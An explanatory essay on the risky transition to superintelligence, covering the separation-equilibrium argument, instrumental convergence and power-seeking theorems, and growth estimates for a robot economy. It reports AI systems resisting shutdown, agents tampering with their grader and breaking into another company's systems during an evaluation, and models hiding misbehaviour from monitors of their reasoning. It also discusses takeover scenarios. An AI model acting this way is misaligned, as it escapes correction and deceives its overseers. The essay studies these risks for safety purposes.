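# The Transition to a Mature Superintelligence: Risks to Humanity Before a Stable Equilibrium

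## What is the transition, and what equilibrium might it lead to?

A superintelligence is an AI system far better than the best humans at almost every kind of intellectual work, including planning and invention. The transition is the period from the first such system to either a lasting arrangement between it and humanity or humanity's end. The scenario is hypothetical. As of December 2026 no system clearly meets the definition, so claims about the transition rest on models, analogies and informed guesses.

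A superintelligence would start out in data centres on Earth, drawing on the same power grids as homes and hospitals, at a time when people could still switch it off. Some people expect that it would eventually have little reason to bother anyone on Earth, because it could get everything it wants from asteroids and sunlight in space. Humanity would have to live through the years before that, which could be dangerous even if the outcome is good.

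### Superintelligence, misalignment and goals

Definitions of superintelligence differ in how capable a system must be. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a forecast of AI progress, defines it as AI "much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks". *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a September 2026 bill by Sanders and Casar, two members of the US Congress, includes any system that matches human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that people could easily modify to do so. It also includes any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, meaning the lasting loss of humanity's power to decide its own future. Under the bill's definition, the transition could begin well before a machine outclassed the best scientists. The stricter definition fits the arguments about the transition better, because most of them assume a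 system that can out-plan everyone who might oppose it.

A misaligned system has aims that conflict with what its developers intended and that give human welfare little or no weight, though it need not hate anyone. The usual explanation for how a highly intelligent system could have such aims is the orthogonality thesis, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) set out in *The Superintelligent Will*. The thesis is that, in principle, a system's intelligence places almost no limit on what its final goal could be. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end, and that skill can serve any purpose. For example, a superintelligent machine's only goal could be to count the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines.

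Bostrom adds some qualifications. For instance, a very simple system could not hold very complex goals, and a mind with an urgent wish to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. He also argues that even if there are objective moral facts that move anyone who fully understands them, a machine might plan superbly and still lack the faculty needed to grasp them.

The orthogonality thesis is a claim about what is possible. It gives no probabilities for the goals that real systems will have, and Bostrom notes that it does not imply that giving a superintelligence a chosen goal would be easy in practice. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) draws the practical lesson that successfully training a very capable system does not guarantee that it will have any particular final goal, including human welfare. Orthogonality alone does not predict conflict. That prediction also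 requires the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that very different final goals lead to the same intermediate aims, such as staying in operation and gaining resources.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) rejects the picture as unrealistic. It argues that perception, learning and reasoning evolved, so what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish, and its intelligence has values from the start. This seems right about animals, but it is less clear what follows for machines that companies train on text. Values that grow out of a need to survive also don't obviously favour humans, and could just as well set a machine against anyone able to switch it off.

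The objection in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) is harder to dismiss because it rests on observed cases. Goals go astray to some degree when a system meets unfamiliar conditions, but no known case comes close to the degree that arguments for catastrophe require. Many of the cases involve very simple systems, such as one that collected keys and ignored the chests, and any current language model can explain why that would be a mistake. The lack of extreme cases is evidence against misalignment that severe. The ability to explain the mistake is weaker evidence, because a system can know what people want without sharing their goals, which is the gap the orthogonality thesis describes. The paper also accepts that a misaligned system might have reason to hide its goals, which makes the lack of extreme cases somewhat less reassuring. Misalignment in a future superintelligence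 is therefore a reasonable assumption to plan around, but nobody has established it.

### The case for separation

If the assumption holds and a superintelligence arrives that does not care about people, it might still leave them alone. "Economic Topology, ASI, and the Separation Equilibrium" (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence) is a short statement of this view. A pseudonymous user, mkualquiera, posted it on 27 February 2025 on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI. The post drew little attention, and LessWrong's *Singularity* index page lists it with 2 points and 11 comments. But it describes the hopeful end state plainly, and mkualquiera later conceded under questioning that the hope does not extend to the transition to it.

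In economics and game theory, an equilibrium is a state that no party gains by leaving. A separation equilibrium is a lasting state in which humans and a superintelligence use different resources and rarely interact, and neither gains by changing this.

The post reaches this conclusion from a general picture of complex systems as regions with connections between them, boundaries around them, and flows of matter, energy or information from one to another. A singularity is a point where the normal rules break down and where things typically flow in but not out. An island is a region that has lost most of its links to the rest. mkualquiera holds that singularities create islands because they draw resources away from their surroundings, run at a different speed, transform whatever passes through them and, in the most powerful cases, finally cut themselves off.

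A superintelligence is then supposed to be a singularity in economic life. Capital, talent and computing power flow into it, and little comes back in a form that human markets recognise. Its dealings become too fast and too complicated for people to take part in. It comes to specialise in resources that people do not value, to which mkualquiera gives joke names such as "hyperwaffles" on the ground that nobody alive could understand the real ones. It earns less and less from human customers, while people wall off their own markets to keep some independence. (Forcing it to stay inside those markets, the post warns, could turn a peaceful parting into a fight.)

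mkualquiera's oddest conclusion from this is that people might later feel as if superintelligence "never happened". The machines would move to orbit, the deep ocean or the asteroids. People would still need food, company and one another's services, so they would keep trading among themselves, with more craft, care work, art and farming than now. Eventually they would take the arrangement for granted, just as people today rarely think about the arrival of literacy or electricity, and historians would give the upheaval a brief chapter.

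Some of this is supported by argument. The claim that humans would keep trading with humans rests on needs that would not go away. The claim about speed is also an argument, in a sense, because if one party completes a million transactions before the other has read the first, they will not share a market for long. In the comments, mkualquiera adds that space holds far more material than Earth, and that fighting over Earth would take more resources than going elsewhere. One can check these claims, or at least estimate the quantities involved.

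The post's central claim is that singularities make islands, and that a strong enough one severs its links completely. This claim rests on comparisons with black holes, isolated places such as Australia and the Galápagos, and the origin of complex cells, which do not hold up well. mkualquiera writes that black holes evaporate and so cut their connection with our universe, but evaporation releases the black hole's energy back as radiation. Complex cells never left the living world they came from; they still eat bacteria and compete with them. Australia is an island because of geology. The post also counts uncontacted tribes among its islands, but their isolation lasts only as long as more powerful neighbours respect it. These problems do not refute separation, but the post offers no mechanism by which a superintelligence would stop taking things that humans need, and no calculation showing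 that neither side would gain by breaking the arrangement, as an equilibrium requires.

### The exchange about the path

On the separation view, a mature system might have access to energy and matter so much better than Earth's that human resources would not be worth its time. The view's weak point, which one reader raised, is that it does not explain why humans would survive the period in which a maturing system "figures all that out." The reader thought it at least as likely that the system would first darken the whole Earth for one to ten years to run more computers, and only with their help work out how to meet its needs without ruining a second living planet. In that case, the separation view would be true of the mature system, but everyone would have died before it applied.

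mkualquiera agreed. Separation describes "a potential end state, not the path to it", the reply ran, and the transition would be extremely dangerous. An early system might recognise separation as its best outcome while still in development, and this could lower the risk somewhat, but nothing guarantees safe passage. The reply then sorted the possibilities. In the best case people keep useful AI tools below the level at which they can improve themselves. In the middle case a superintelligence emerges and separates without destroying humanity, and in the worst case humanity dies out during the transition.

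mkualquiera's essay describes a peaceful outcome, but in the comments mkualquiera says the best case is one without a superintelligence and advises against building one. The reader had already reached the same conclusion, reasoning that if the machines will leave and take their benefits with them, humanity runs the risk for very little. mkualquiera nonetheless thinks that somebody will almost certainly create a superintelligence by accident at some point, and so would put the effort into surviving the transition and finding ways to negotiate with the system afterwards.

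A second line of comments concerned resources. If value flows one way, into the machine economy, and the machines want some of the things that people want, then the flow is a drain and the two sides are competing. mkualquiera accepted this too and named three conditions under which separation would fail:

- the system runs short of resources early on, before it has developed alternatives;
- some resource with no substitute exists only where humans live;
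- the system's goals specifically require it to consume things that humans value.

mkualquiera considers all three unlikely. For the first, that is hard to square with the rest of the exchange. When a reader objected that a system starting from Earth would find Earth's materials easier to reach than any others, mkualquiera replied that space was "not that much harder", but also granted that the overlap in wants is greatest at the early stages, when machine technology is roughly at the human level. That comes close to describing an early shortage.

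The reply also pointed out that Earth makes up only 0.0003% of the mass in the solar system, so humans need only be slightly harder to take apart than everything else to delay this. The percentage is correct but rather misleading, because the Sun accounts for more than 99% of the total and no young machine economy is going to mine it. Earth has about half the mass of the four rocky planets. In the first years, the relevant quantity is the mass a system can reach from Earth, where it is located.

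### When the transition starts and ends

When the transition starts depends on how it is defined, and people already disagree about whether it has started. Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, has said that the singularity has arrived. The two South African experts in van Rooyen's (2026) article, *SA experts split on whether the singularity has begun*, agree on the test for that claim but disagree on whether it has been met. The term is also ambiguous, with meanings on LessWrong that range from a period of rapid change to the creation of greater-than-human intelligence.

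Forecasts now place the stricter event sooner, though they are judgements and differ widely among people who have read the same evidence. In November 2026, Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reported experts as saying that superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as 2027. According to Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, the AI Futures Project gives a probability of 35% to 65% that by the end of that year some AI will match or exceed top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, a slightly lower bar than being much better than they are. Tadepalli doubts the forecast because it relies on evidence that AI is speeding up AI research at one company, Anthropic, which does not show whether the gains will carry over to fields where data are slow to collect. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, describes a more alarming prediction by the AI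 safety researcher Paul Christiano, who sees a potential takeover within six to twelve months, in which misaligned AI systems gain effectively all power against human wishes.

The end of the transition is even harder to pinpoint. The transition could end in separation, secure human control, a settled world in which people live on without power, or human extinction. A takeover would not necessarily end it. If machines seized power in the second year and then spent eight more covering the land with factories, it would remain uncertain throughout those eight years whether anyone would survive.

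Four things change during the transition. The system needs more resources, which at first come from supplies that humans also use. It depends less on human labour, factories and power supply as machines take over the work. It becomes less vulnerable, because people can cut its power or destroy its chips early on but not later. It also learns more, including what resources it needs and where else to get them.

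These changes need not happen at the same time, and their order may matter more than the total length of the transition. For example, a system might be able to do without human workers in its fourth year but be unable to get materials from space until its ninth. For those five years, it would no longer need people but would still need their planet. If it gained access to space first, there would be no such period.

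### What "more dangerous" means

The claim that the transition is more dangerous than the end state compares risk per year, not total risk. Suppose, using invented numbers, that humanity runs a 5% risk of extinction in each year of a ten-year transition and a 0.01% risk in each year of the end state. The chance of surviving the transition is 0.95^10, or about 60%, so its total risk is about 40%. Ten years in the end state would carry a total risk of about 0.1%, and it would take about 5,100 years for that total to reach 40%.

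The yearly risk need not be constant. The total for the decade would be the same if one year carried a 40% risk and the other nine carried none, or if there were a 40% chance that the system was hostile from the start and certain to strike at some point in the decade. In the second case, each year without an attack would be some evidence that the system is harmless, but only weak evidence if a hostile system would wait until it was strong.

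The calculation also weakens the case for a safe end state, because a fixed annual risk accumulates, however small it is. At 0.01% a year, a person who lives for eighty years faces a risk of only about 0.8%, but humanity's extinction becomes almost certain over a long enough period. Only a risk that keeps falling avoids this. If the 0.01% halved every century, the total risk over all future time would be about 2%. mkualquiera's post does not settle whether separation would last well enough for the risk to fall like that.

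## Why would a growing superintelligence seek resources and security?

The danger of the transition depends partly on what a superintelligence would try to obtain during it. Nobody knows what final goal a misaligned system would have, but we may be able to predict some of its behaviour anyway. According to the instrumental convergence thesis, some intermediate aims help with nearly every goal. The thesis rests on an informal argument, several mathematical results of limited scope and a small amount of evidence from present systems.

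### From a harmless goal to a harmful plan

The AI researcher Steve Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, argued that a system with harmless goals can still do harm. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a ten-minute presentation of the argument, uses the example of a robot that only plays chess. The reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. The robot chooses whichever actions it expects to lead to the most chess wins.
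2. If someone switches it off, it plays no more games. It therefore has a reason to prevent this, even though nobody gave it a fear of death.
3. Better software would improve its play in every later game, so it has a reason to improve itself.
4. If someone changed its goal to winning at draughts, it would win less chess. It therefore has a reason to protect its present goal.
5. Space, time, matter and usable energy help with almost any goal, and here they could become computers that search through more moves. The robot has a reason to acquire them, and nothing in a goal about chess counts against taking them from somebody else.

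Omohundro concluded that unless its designers were very careful, the robot would behave like "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess". It would resist anyone who tried to unplug it, copy itself onto other people's machines and steal resources. It might soon find ways around rules against this. If engineers stopped it from changing its own code, for example, it could write a second program to do the forbidden work.

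Omohundro also claimed that almost any sufficiently powerful system would come to pursue its goals consistently, whatever its original design. He imagined someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. Such a person could drive in circles for ever, wasting time and fuel, and a system able to rewrite itself would have a reason to remove flaws like this. Bostrom thinks this reason is weaker than Omohundro suggests, because an agent loses little by keeping its inconsistencies if it refuses to bet or does not expect anyone to exploit them. A superintelligence could therefore be less consistent than the chess robot, and the five steps would then predict its behaviour less well.

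Bostrom restated the argument as a thesis that certain aims would make an agent more likely to achieve its final goal, across a wide range of goals and situations. He lists five: staying in existence, keeping one's final goals, becoming more intelligent, developing better technology and acquiring resources. He dislikes Omohundro's word "drive" because it suggests an urge. People file tax returns for instrumental reasons, for example, without having a drive to do so.

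Software can survive the loss of the machine it runs on. Bostrom points out that a program able to copy itself may place little value on any one copy, but that it has reason to preserve its goal. A system that expected people to switch it off could start by spreading copies of itself, which would probably take far fewer resources than defending a data centre.

Resources also provide security. Bostrom mentions backup systems and perimeter defences, and argues that even a system that cared only about its home planet could use material from the rest of the cosmos to protect that planet. A modest goal does not necessarily limit how many resources a system would use. A system whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips could, after making them, keep using resources to recheck the count for as long as this didn't take away from anything else it cared about.

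A young system would often not meet that condition. Bostrom accepts that an agent without easy ways to acquire resources, or to turn raw material into something useful, may do better not to use what it has to expand. Such a system would probably work on its intelligence and technology before seeking land. But its need for security would be greatest at the start, because people could most easily switch it off then.

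### Why indifference would not protect people

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) presents a mathematical model in which an agent that does not care what happens in a region still takes the region's resources whenever the net effect helps it achieve its goals. This is nearly the opposite of the separation view, which holds that a superintelligence with no interest in people would have little reason to bother them.

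The model divides the universe into regions. At each step the agent chooses an action for every region, and the action changes that region's state. The agent also has a pool of resources, such as energy, matter or technology, which it shares out among the regions. Some actions are possible only with enough resources, and actions can use resources up or yield new ones. When the agent stops, it gives each region's final state a score and adds up the scores:

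U = U_1 + U_2 + ... + U_n

The agent always follows a plan that gives the highest possible total score across all regions. If it is indifferent to a region, that region's score is the same whatever happens there, so anything the agent does there must be to raise the scores of other regions.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a series of actions a "cheap lunch" if it may need resources to start but returns them all, plus extra. Solar panels are an example, since they eventually return more energy than it took to make them. Let u be the best score the agent could reach in the regions outside the humans' region, using only the resources already there. Their main theorem is that if a cheap lunch in the humans' region would provide enough resources for a plan that scores more than u in those other regions, every optimal plan takes resources from the humans' region. This is because a plan that left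 the humans' region alone could score at most u elsewhere, so the agent could replace it with a better one.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the agent can score 100 without the humans' resources and 103 with them. An agent indifferent to the region would take them to gain the extra 3 points. An agent that cared slightly about the region would still take them if the region's state could change its score by at most 2 points. The theorem stops applying only once that figure reaches 3.

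A toy model called the Bit Universe shows how an agent pursuing its own goal can leave humans with nothing. Each region is a row of bits. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which gives it one unit of energy and permanently turns the bit into a useless X, and it can spend one unit to change a 0 into a 1. Suppose its own region starts as 000, the humans' region starts as 101, and it wants as many 1s as possible in its own region. If it leaves the humans' bits alone, it has to burn one of its own bits to change another and ends up with a single 1. If it burns all three of the humans' bits, it ends up with 111 and the humans are left with XXX.

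People might not be safer even if the agent cared about their region. An agent that also valued 1s there would turn some of the humans' bits into 1s and burn nearly all the others, regardless of the pattern the humans preferred. In the real world, a superintelligence with mistaken ideas about what Earth should be like might rebuild it instead of stripping it for resources, and people might not survive in either case.

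Benson-Tilsen and Soares argue that a superintelligence could take Earth's resources as well as those in space. They are answering the common objection that it would leave Earth alone because space contains far more energy and matter. Someone who finds a $100 note on the pavement has no less reason to pick up the $20 note next to it. To show that a superintelligence would leave Earth alone, one has to show that taking Earth's resources would use up more than they would add to what it gets elsewhere. Benson-Tilsen and Soares think this would be hard to show, given how easily humans already make a surplus from the living world.

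The argument is less decisive for a young system, because the theorem requires that taking a region's resources not tie up anything the agent needs for its plans elsewhere. A system with a few thousand robots cannot use them all to clear farmland and build rockets at once, so it might leave the farmland alone for a while. On the other hand, distant regions in the model can be out of reach until the agent has gathered the resources for the journey, and a system that starts on Earth would have to gather them there. Which effect is larger depends on quantities such as how much energy and land the machines need.

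The theorem is also weaker than the word "strip" suggests, because it guarantees only that the agent takes something from the region at some point, which could be a little sunlight from a desert. The agent empties the region only if each further unit is worth taking, as in the Bit Universe. The theorem also doesn't establish when the agent will act, because the agent scores only the final state and has no reason to hurry. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge other simplifications. Their agent can find the best plan however hard the search is, and it stands outside the world it acts on, so the model represents the agent's possible destruction only crudely. The theorem does show that indifference alone gives people no protection, so any protection would have to come from the resources the agent would use up in taking what they have.

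### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Benson-Tilsen and Soares begin with an agent whose goal is fixed. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, ask how many goals would make gaining power the best strategy. They use Markov decision processes, a standard model in which an agent moves between states by choosing actions. A reward function represents the agent's goal by giving every state a number. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that earns as much reward as possible.

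They define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and measure it like this:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average of [V(s) − R(s)]

Here V(s) is the most reward the agent can earn starting from state s, and R(s) is the reward for s itself, which the formula subtracts because the agent is already in s. The discount rate γ (gamma) lies between 0 and 1, and the closer it is to 1, the more the agent cares about the distant future. The average is over many possible reward functions.

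A small decision tree shows why power tends to be useful. An agent can accept permanent shutdown, or it can stay on and then settle permanently in a laboratory or a factory. Its goal is to maximize its average reward over a very long time, so only its final state matters. Any three different rewards, such as 9, 5 and 1, can be assigned to the three final states in six ways.

| Off | Laboratory | Factory | Best choice at the start |
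|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 5 | 1 | Accept shutdown |
| 9 | 1 | 5 | Accept shutdown |
| 5 | 9 | 1 | Stay on |
| 5 | 1 | 9 | Stay on |
| 1 | 9 | 5 | Stay on |
| 1 | 5 | 9 | Stay on |

Staying on is best in four cases out of six, only because it gives the agent two places to go, while switching off gives it one. The agent has no built-in preference for survival. With ten places to go, staying on would be best in ten of every eleven cases. Staying on also gives the agent more power by the measure used here. If each reward is a random number between 0 and 1, the off state has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. The state where the agent can still choose between laboratory and factory has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two draws.

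Turner and colleagues proved a general version of this for agents that maximise their average reward. If an agent cannot leave shutdown but could settle in another state instead, at least half of the ways of shuffling any reward function make avoiding shutdown optimal. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), Turner and Tadepalli raised the share to at least three quarters for one toy example, and suggested that perhaps only one reward function in a million would make it best for Pac-Man to die immediately. Their argument also covers many agents that are not perfectly optimal, as long as changing an agent's goal can redirect its choices in the right way.

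These figures are shares of possible reward functions. They would be probabilities only if every shuffle were equally likely, and Turner and colleagues note that some may be more likely than others. The preference for more options also depends on how much the agent cares about the future. In their example, an agent that cares only about its next reward has no general preference for the branch with more options, because the extra options come too late to affect that reward. They also give a case in which gaining power is a detour for most goals.

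Most importantly, the theorems do not cover harm to people. Turner and colleagues conjecture that far-sighted optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, but say they do not yet formally understand when power-seeking takes power away from others. A later update to the conference version, *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), adds that optimal policies can differ greatly from what real systems learn.

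### Would a trained system behave this way?

Developers reward a system for behaving well rather than picking its goals at random, and one would hope this removes most of the dangerous goals. Krakovna and Kramar (2023) examined how much it would help in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*.

Krakovna and Kramar's answer starts from the fact that different goals can produce identical behaviour in training. In the video game CoinRun, for example, researchers trained an agent to reach a coin that was always at the end of the level. The agent could have learned to pursue either the coin or the end of the level, and both goals would have earned full reward. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end. Krakovna and Kramar call all the goals that fit an agent's behaviour in training its training-compatible goal set.

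Suppose a trained agent enters a new kind of situation, where it can either shut down or carry on. None of the states ahead occurred in training, so a goal can assign them any rewards and still fit the agent's earlier behavior. Shutdown gives its reward once, while some of the other states can give theirs repeatedly. If a goal makes shutdown the best choice, swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for one of these repeatable states produces another goal that fits the training equally well but makes carrying on the better choice.

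If there are n repeatable states and the agent is far-sighted enough, each goal that favours shutdown has n counterparts that favour continuing to run. At least n/(n + 1) of the training-compatible goals therefore lead the agent to avoid shutdown. With nine repeatable states, that is at least 90%.

The 90% figure depends on simplifying assumptions, so it should not be read as the chance that a real system would resist. Krakovna and Kramar assume that the agent learns a goal and that every compatible goal is equally likely, whereas real training probably favours some goals heavily over others. They also assume that rewards are never negative, so carrying on can never be worse than getting no reward. A system that counted breaking a rule as a serious loss might prefer to stop.

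They also assume that the new situation never leads to a state the agent encountered in training. This is a strong assumption, and developers could make it less likely to hold by training systems to accept shutdown in many realistic settings. But a superintelligence able to prevent its own shutdown for the first time would still be in a partly new situation that its developers could hardly rehearse at full scale. The theorem does establish that good behaviour in training cannot by itself rule out resistance later.

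Competition could also favour resource-seeking systems without any of them planning it. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, treat families of AI models as populations that vary, copy themselves through deployment and compete for computing power. In their model, some systems spend part of their resources on helping humans, while others spend everything on replicating themselves. The others spread faster unless humans specifically reward the helpful ones. This result is theoretical, but unlike the other arguments, it does not assume that the systems have coherent goals.

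### How strong is the tendency?

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow argues in *Instrumental Divergence* that the usual argument confuses two claims, that power would be useful to a superintelligence that had it and that trying to get power would be rational. The first may be true, but the second does not follow from it. A billion dollars would help most people achieve their goals, yet few try to become billionaires, because the attempt would take up their lives and probably fail. Similarly, a superintelligence that only wanted to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible would gain nothing by hoarding resources first, since that would delay the milk.

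Gallow then asks what a superintelligence would do if its desires were a random draw from all possible desires. He represents desires as a number for each complete way the world could go. He assumes that every outcome has the same expected number, that the distribution is symmetrical, and that how much the system likes some outcomes is independent of how much it likes the rest. In a one-off decision between any two actions, the system is then equally likely to prefer either, even if one is seizing a power station and the other is leaving it alone.

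Some biases appear when there are more than two options or several decisions in a row. The system is somewhat more likely to choose actions whose results are predictable. In many decisions it is more likely to keep its desires than to change them, as Bostrom expected. It also leans towards actions that leave it more choices later. For example, if it is offered five prizes, one a day, and can take only one, it waits on the first day unless it likes the first prize best, which has a probability of one in five.

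A plan that gives a system more choices later can, however, put its survival at risk. Gallow describes a system that can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, with a one in six chance of dying. If it survives, it faces the same choice again. Roulette leads to more possible choices, so a system with random desires is more likely to play than to take the safe option, at least if it can commit to a plan in advance. Gallow adds that an option can be likelier than the alternatives and still be unlikely. People asked for a number between one and a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they are very unlikely to say either.

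Gallow's reasoning gives the same answer as the small decision tree above, where shutdown is best for a third of goals. The disagreement is mostly over what a goal can cover. Gallow's system may care about every detail of how events unfold, including whether it interrupts its calculations to take over a power station. Random preferences of that kind are as likely to count against the takeover as for it. But people usually give machines goals about results, such as winning games or curing a disease, and leave most other details open. Energy and computers help with such goals far more often than they hurt, so Gallow's assumption of random desires probably understates the tendency to seek resources.

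But developers also train language models to follow rules of conduct, such as not stealing, and a system that had internalized those rules would have a reason not to grab resources. How strong the tendency is in practice depends on which goals and rules training produces, and that can't be worked out from the theorems. Gallow largely agrees and calls for more empirical work. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* also finds at least some truth in the claim that power is a convergent goal, but warns that the claim may predict little, because an agent's options can't always be ranked by how much power they provide.

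Even a system that sought power would not have to seek it over people. Potapov (2026), in *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off-Earth Autonomy*, observes that the theorems measure power within a fixed environment, which readers tend to picture as Earth. A system that could build its own industry in space might do better to cooperate with humans while it still needed their factories, then move away to reduce the risk of being shut down. It would still want resources and security, and until it left it would need Earth for some of them. Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, models whether a system would gain by fighting, based on its risk of being shut down and what it would lose in a conflict.

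### What present systems have done

There is now some evidence of such behaviour in real systems. Schlatter and colleagues put language models in simple environments where the models could be shut down before finishing their task. According to Potapov's summary of the results, some of the leading models occasionally subverted the shutdown mechanism.

The main objection to these experiments is that unclear instructions explain much of the effect. A model told both to finish a task and to allow a shutdown may misinterpret which instruction takes priority, and its behavior then looks like self-preservation but is closer to a misunderstanding. Researchers can test this by stating in the instructions that the shutdown takes priority. If the resistance stops, confusion was probably the cause, but confusion is a less plausible explanation if it continues.

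The reply is a good reason not to think the models wish to live. It is less of an answer to Omohundro, because his chess robot has no such wish and resists being switched off only because it can't win games while it is off. A model that puts its task ahead of a shutdown when its orders are unclear is showing a mild form of the same resistance. But if clearer orders are enough to stop it, the tendency in these models is weak and easy to correct, unlike what we would expect from a system that strongly protects its goal.

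A more serious case occurred in 2026, during an OpenAI evaluation of its AI agents' capabilities. Lo and Zhao, citing accounts by OpenAI and by Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, report that about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents in the evaluation took part in an intrusion into Hugging Face's production systems. Much of the agents' activity went into understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them.

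Omohundro anticipated something like the tampering. He described a chess program whose goal is to maximise its internal count of wins, so it raises the count without playing any chess. An agent that wants a high grade has a similar reason to interfere with the grader. The intrusion is closer to what instrumental convergence predicts, because the agents broke into another company's computers.

Agents that run on the same model, or that can pass ideas to one another, are not 700 independent tests, because a single bad idea could have spread through most of the group. An evaluation of capability may also push agents to try everything they can, so the share is weak evidence of how often they would break into other people's systems in ordinary use. Still, the incident shows that a large group of present-day agents can cross a serious boundary without superhuman abilities.

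These cases are a long way from superintelligence. As reported, neither system gathered resources over months for a goal of its own, and a score or an unfinished task was enough to explain what the agents did. The cases support the basic mechanism, in which a system works around whatever stands between it and its objective, but they provide much less evidence about how strong that mechanism would be in a more capable system. Such a system might understand better what people wanted and cause fewer accidents of this kind.

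It might also be better at hiding them. Lo and Zhao cite a 2025 experiment in which Baker and colleagues penalised reasoning models for misbehaviour visible in their written reasoning. Under strong pressure, the models learned to conceal the misbehaviour and carried on with it. If incidents like the one at Hugging Face became rarer as systems improved, people would therefore have to find out whether the systems had stopped seeking unauthorised access and resources or were only hiding it.

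## How much of Earth could a growing machine economy use, and how soon?

A system that seeks resources threatens people only if it can use enough to crowd them out, and so far AI's share is small. Data centres used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025 (International Energy Agency, *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*), an average of about 55 gigawatts. *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (Nachtrieb and Smith, 2026) puts the world's total energy use at 633 exajoules a year, or about 20 terawatts (20,000 gigawatts). Data centres therefore use roughly 0.3% of the world's energy, and much of their work is unrelated to AI.

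Data centres' electricity demand rose by 17% in 2025, against 3% for all electricity, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*. The agency expects it to reach about 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, roughly double the 2025 level. Growth would be much faster in an industrial explosion, the very rapid growth of physical production once machines can build more machines without human labour. Nobody has seen one, so the estimates combine measured quantities with an assumption of full automation.

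### From human hands to robot factories

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar divide the process into three stages in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which they describe as a rough research note. (Forethought is a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI.)

At first, AI directs human workers. It watches what they do through phones or other sensors they carry, advises them as they work and reorganises their factories. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that better direction would double workers' output, better management would triple the output of firms, and office workers moving into manual jobs would double the total again. Together these multiply output by 12, which they round to about 10. The gain comes only once, because there is a limit to how efficiently people can work. The estimate may also be too high. The best firms are presumably productive partly because they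 hire the best workers, so multiplying the worker and firm factors counts some of the gain twice.

Robot factories come next. No single robot has to copy itself, as long as a whole set of factories can make every part of another set. The number of robots in the world last took six years to double. With today's physical technology and plenty of cheap AI to run it, Davidson and Hadshar think a doubling would initially take about a year. They estimate this in two ways:

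- US manufacturers produce roughly $1 of value a year for every $2 of buildings and equipment they own. If all of that value went into new buildings and equipment, the stock would double in about two years, and better management by AI could shorten this to a year or less.
- A humanoid robot that costs $100,000 and does $240,000 worth of work a year pays for itself in five months. But the robots would also need new factories, and building those in a hurry is expensive, which lengthens the time to one or two years. Savings on human planning and engineering bring it back to about one.

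Growth would then speed up as robots became cheaper to make. Based on other industries, Davidson and Hadshar expect the number of robots to double one to five times before the growth rate doubles. If it takes three doublings, the first three would take three years in total, the next three eighteen months, and the three after that nine months. The number of robots would grow 512-fold in a little over five years.

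The last stage is nanotechnology, in which very small machines build a wide range of structures. Small things tend to reproduce faster than large ones. Some bacteria double in hours, fruit flies in days and rats in about six weeks. Davidson and Hadshar give more weight to the animals than to the bacteria, because machines that rebuild an economy would have to behave in complicated ways. They suggest that robots could at best double in days or weeks. Fruit flies show that something with a brain can multiply that quickly, but they don't have to make steel or computer chips, and nobody knows whether machines that did could double as fast.

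### Doubling in a year with existing methods

*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) reaches a similar figure for robot factories from much more detailed data. Damon Binder is a researcher at Coefficient Giving, a grant-making organisation. He assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the mental work humans do at a competitive cost, but not superintelligence or any other new technology. He argues that AGI could also operate robots.

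He uses US government input-output tables, which record what every industry buys from every other. The 2017 tables cover 402 industries. The entry for aluminium smelting, for example, includes the electricity, ore and machining that smelters use. Other tables list the buildings and equipment each industry owns.

The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to calculate the fastest rate at which an economy like this can grow if it reinvests everything it produces. At that rate all industries grow in step, and their output has three uses:

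x = Ax + Dx + gBx

Here x is a list of each industry's yearly output. Ax is what the industries use up as inputs, Dx is the equipment that replaces what wears out, and gBx is the new equipment they need to grow at rate g. The maximum growth rate is the value of g at which the equation balances and every industry produces something.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose an economy has a single industry. Each dollar of yearly output uses up 40 cents of inputs and 10 cents of equipment, and takes $1 of equipment to produce. That leaves 50 cents for growth, so the growth rate g is 0.5 per year and output doubles in about 1.4 years.

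The equation predicts much faster growth than today's because it contains no workers. Today there is little point in building factories that nobody is free to staff. People also consume about four-fifths of what the economy produces, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment.

In the first part of a series, *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), Binder adds costs to the calculation one at a time. The figures below assume that plants run around the clock, as in a wartime mobilisation.

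| Included in the model | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| Free labour | 10 months |
| + the cost of robots and computers | 11 months |
| + more expensive mining and energy | 12 months |
| + construction delays | 14 months |
| + some output going to consumers | 26 months |

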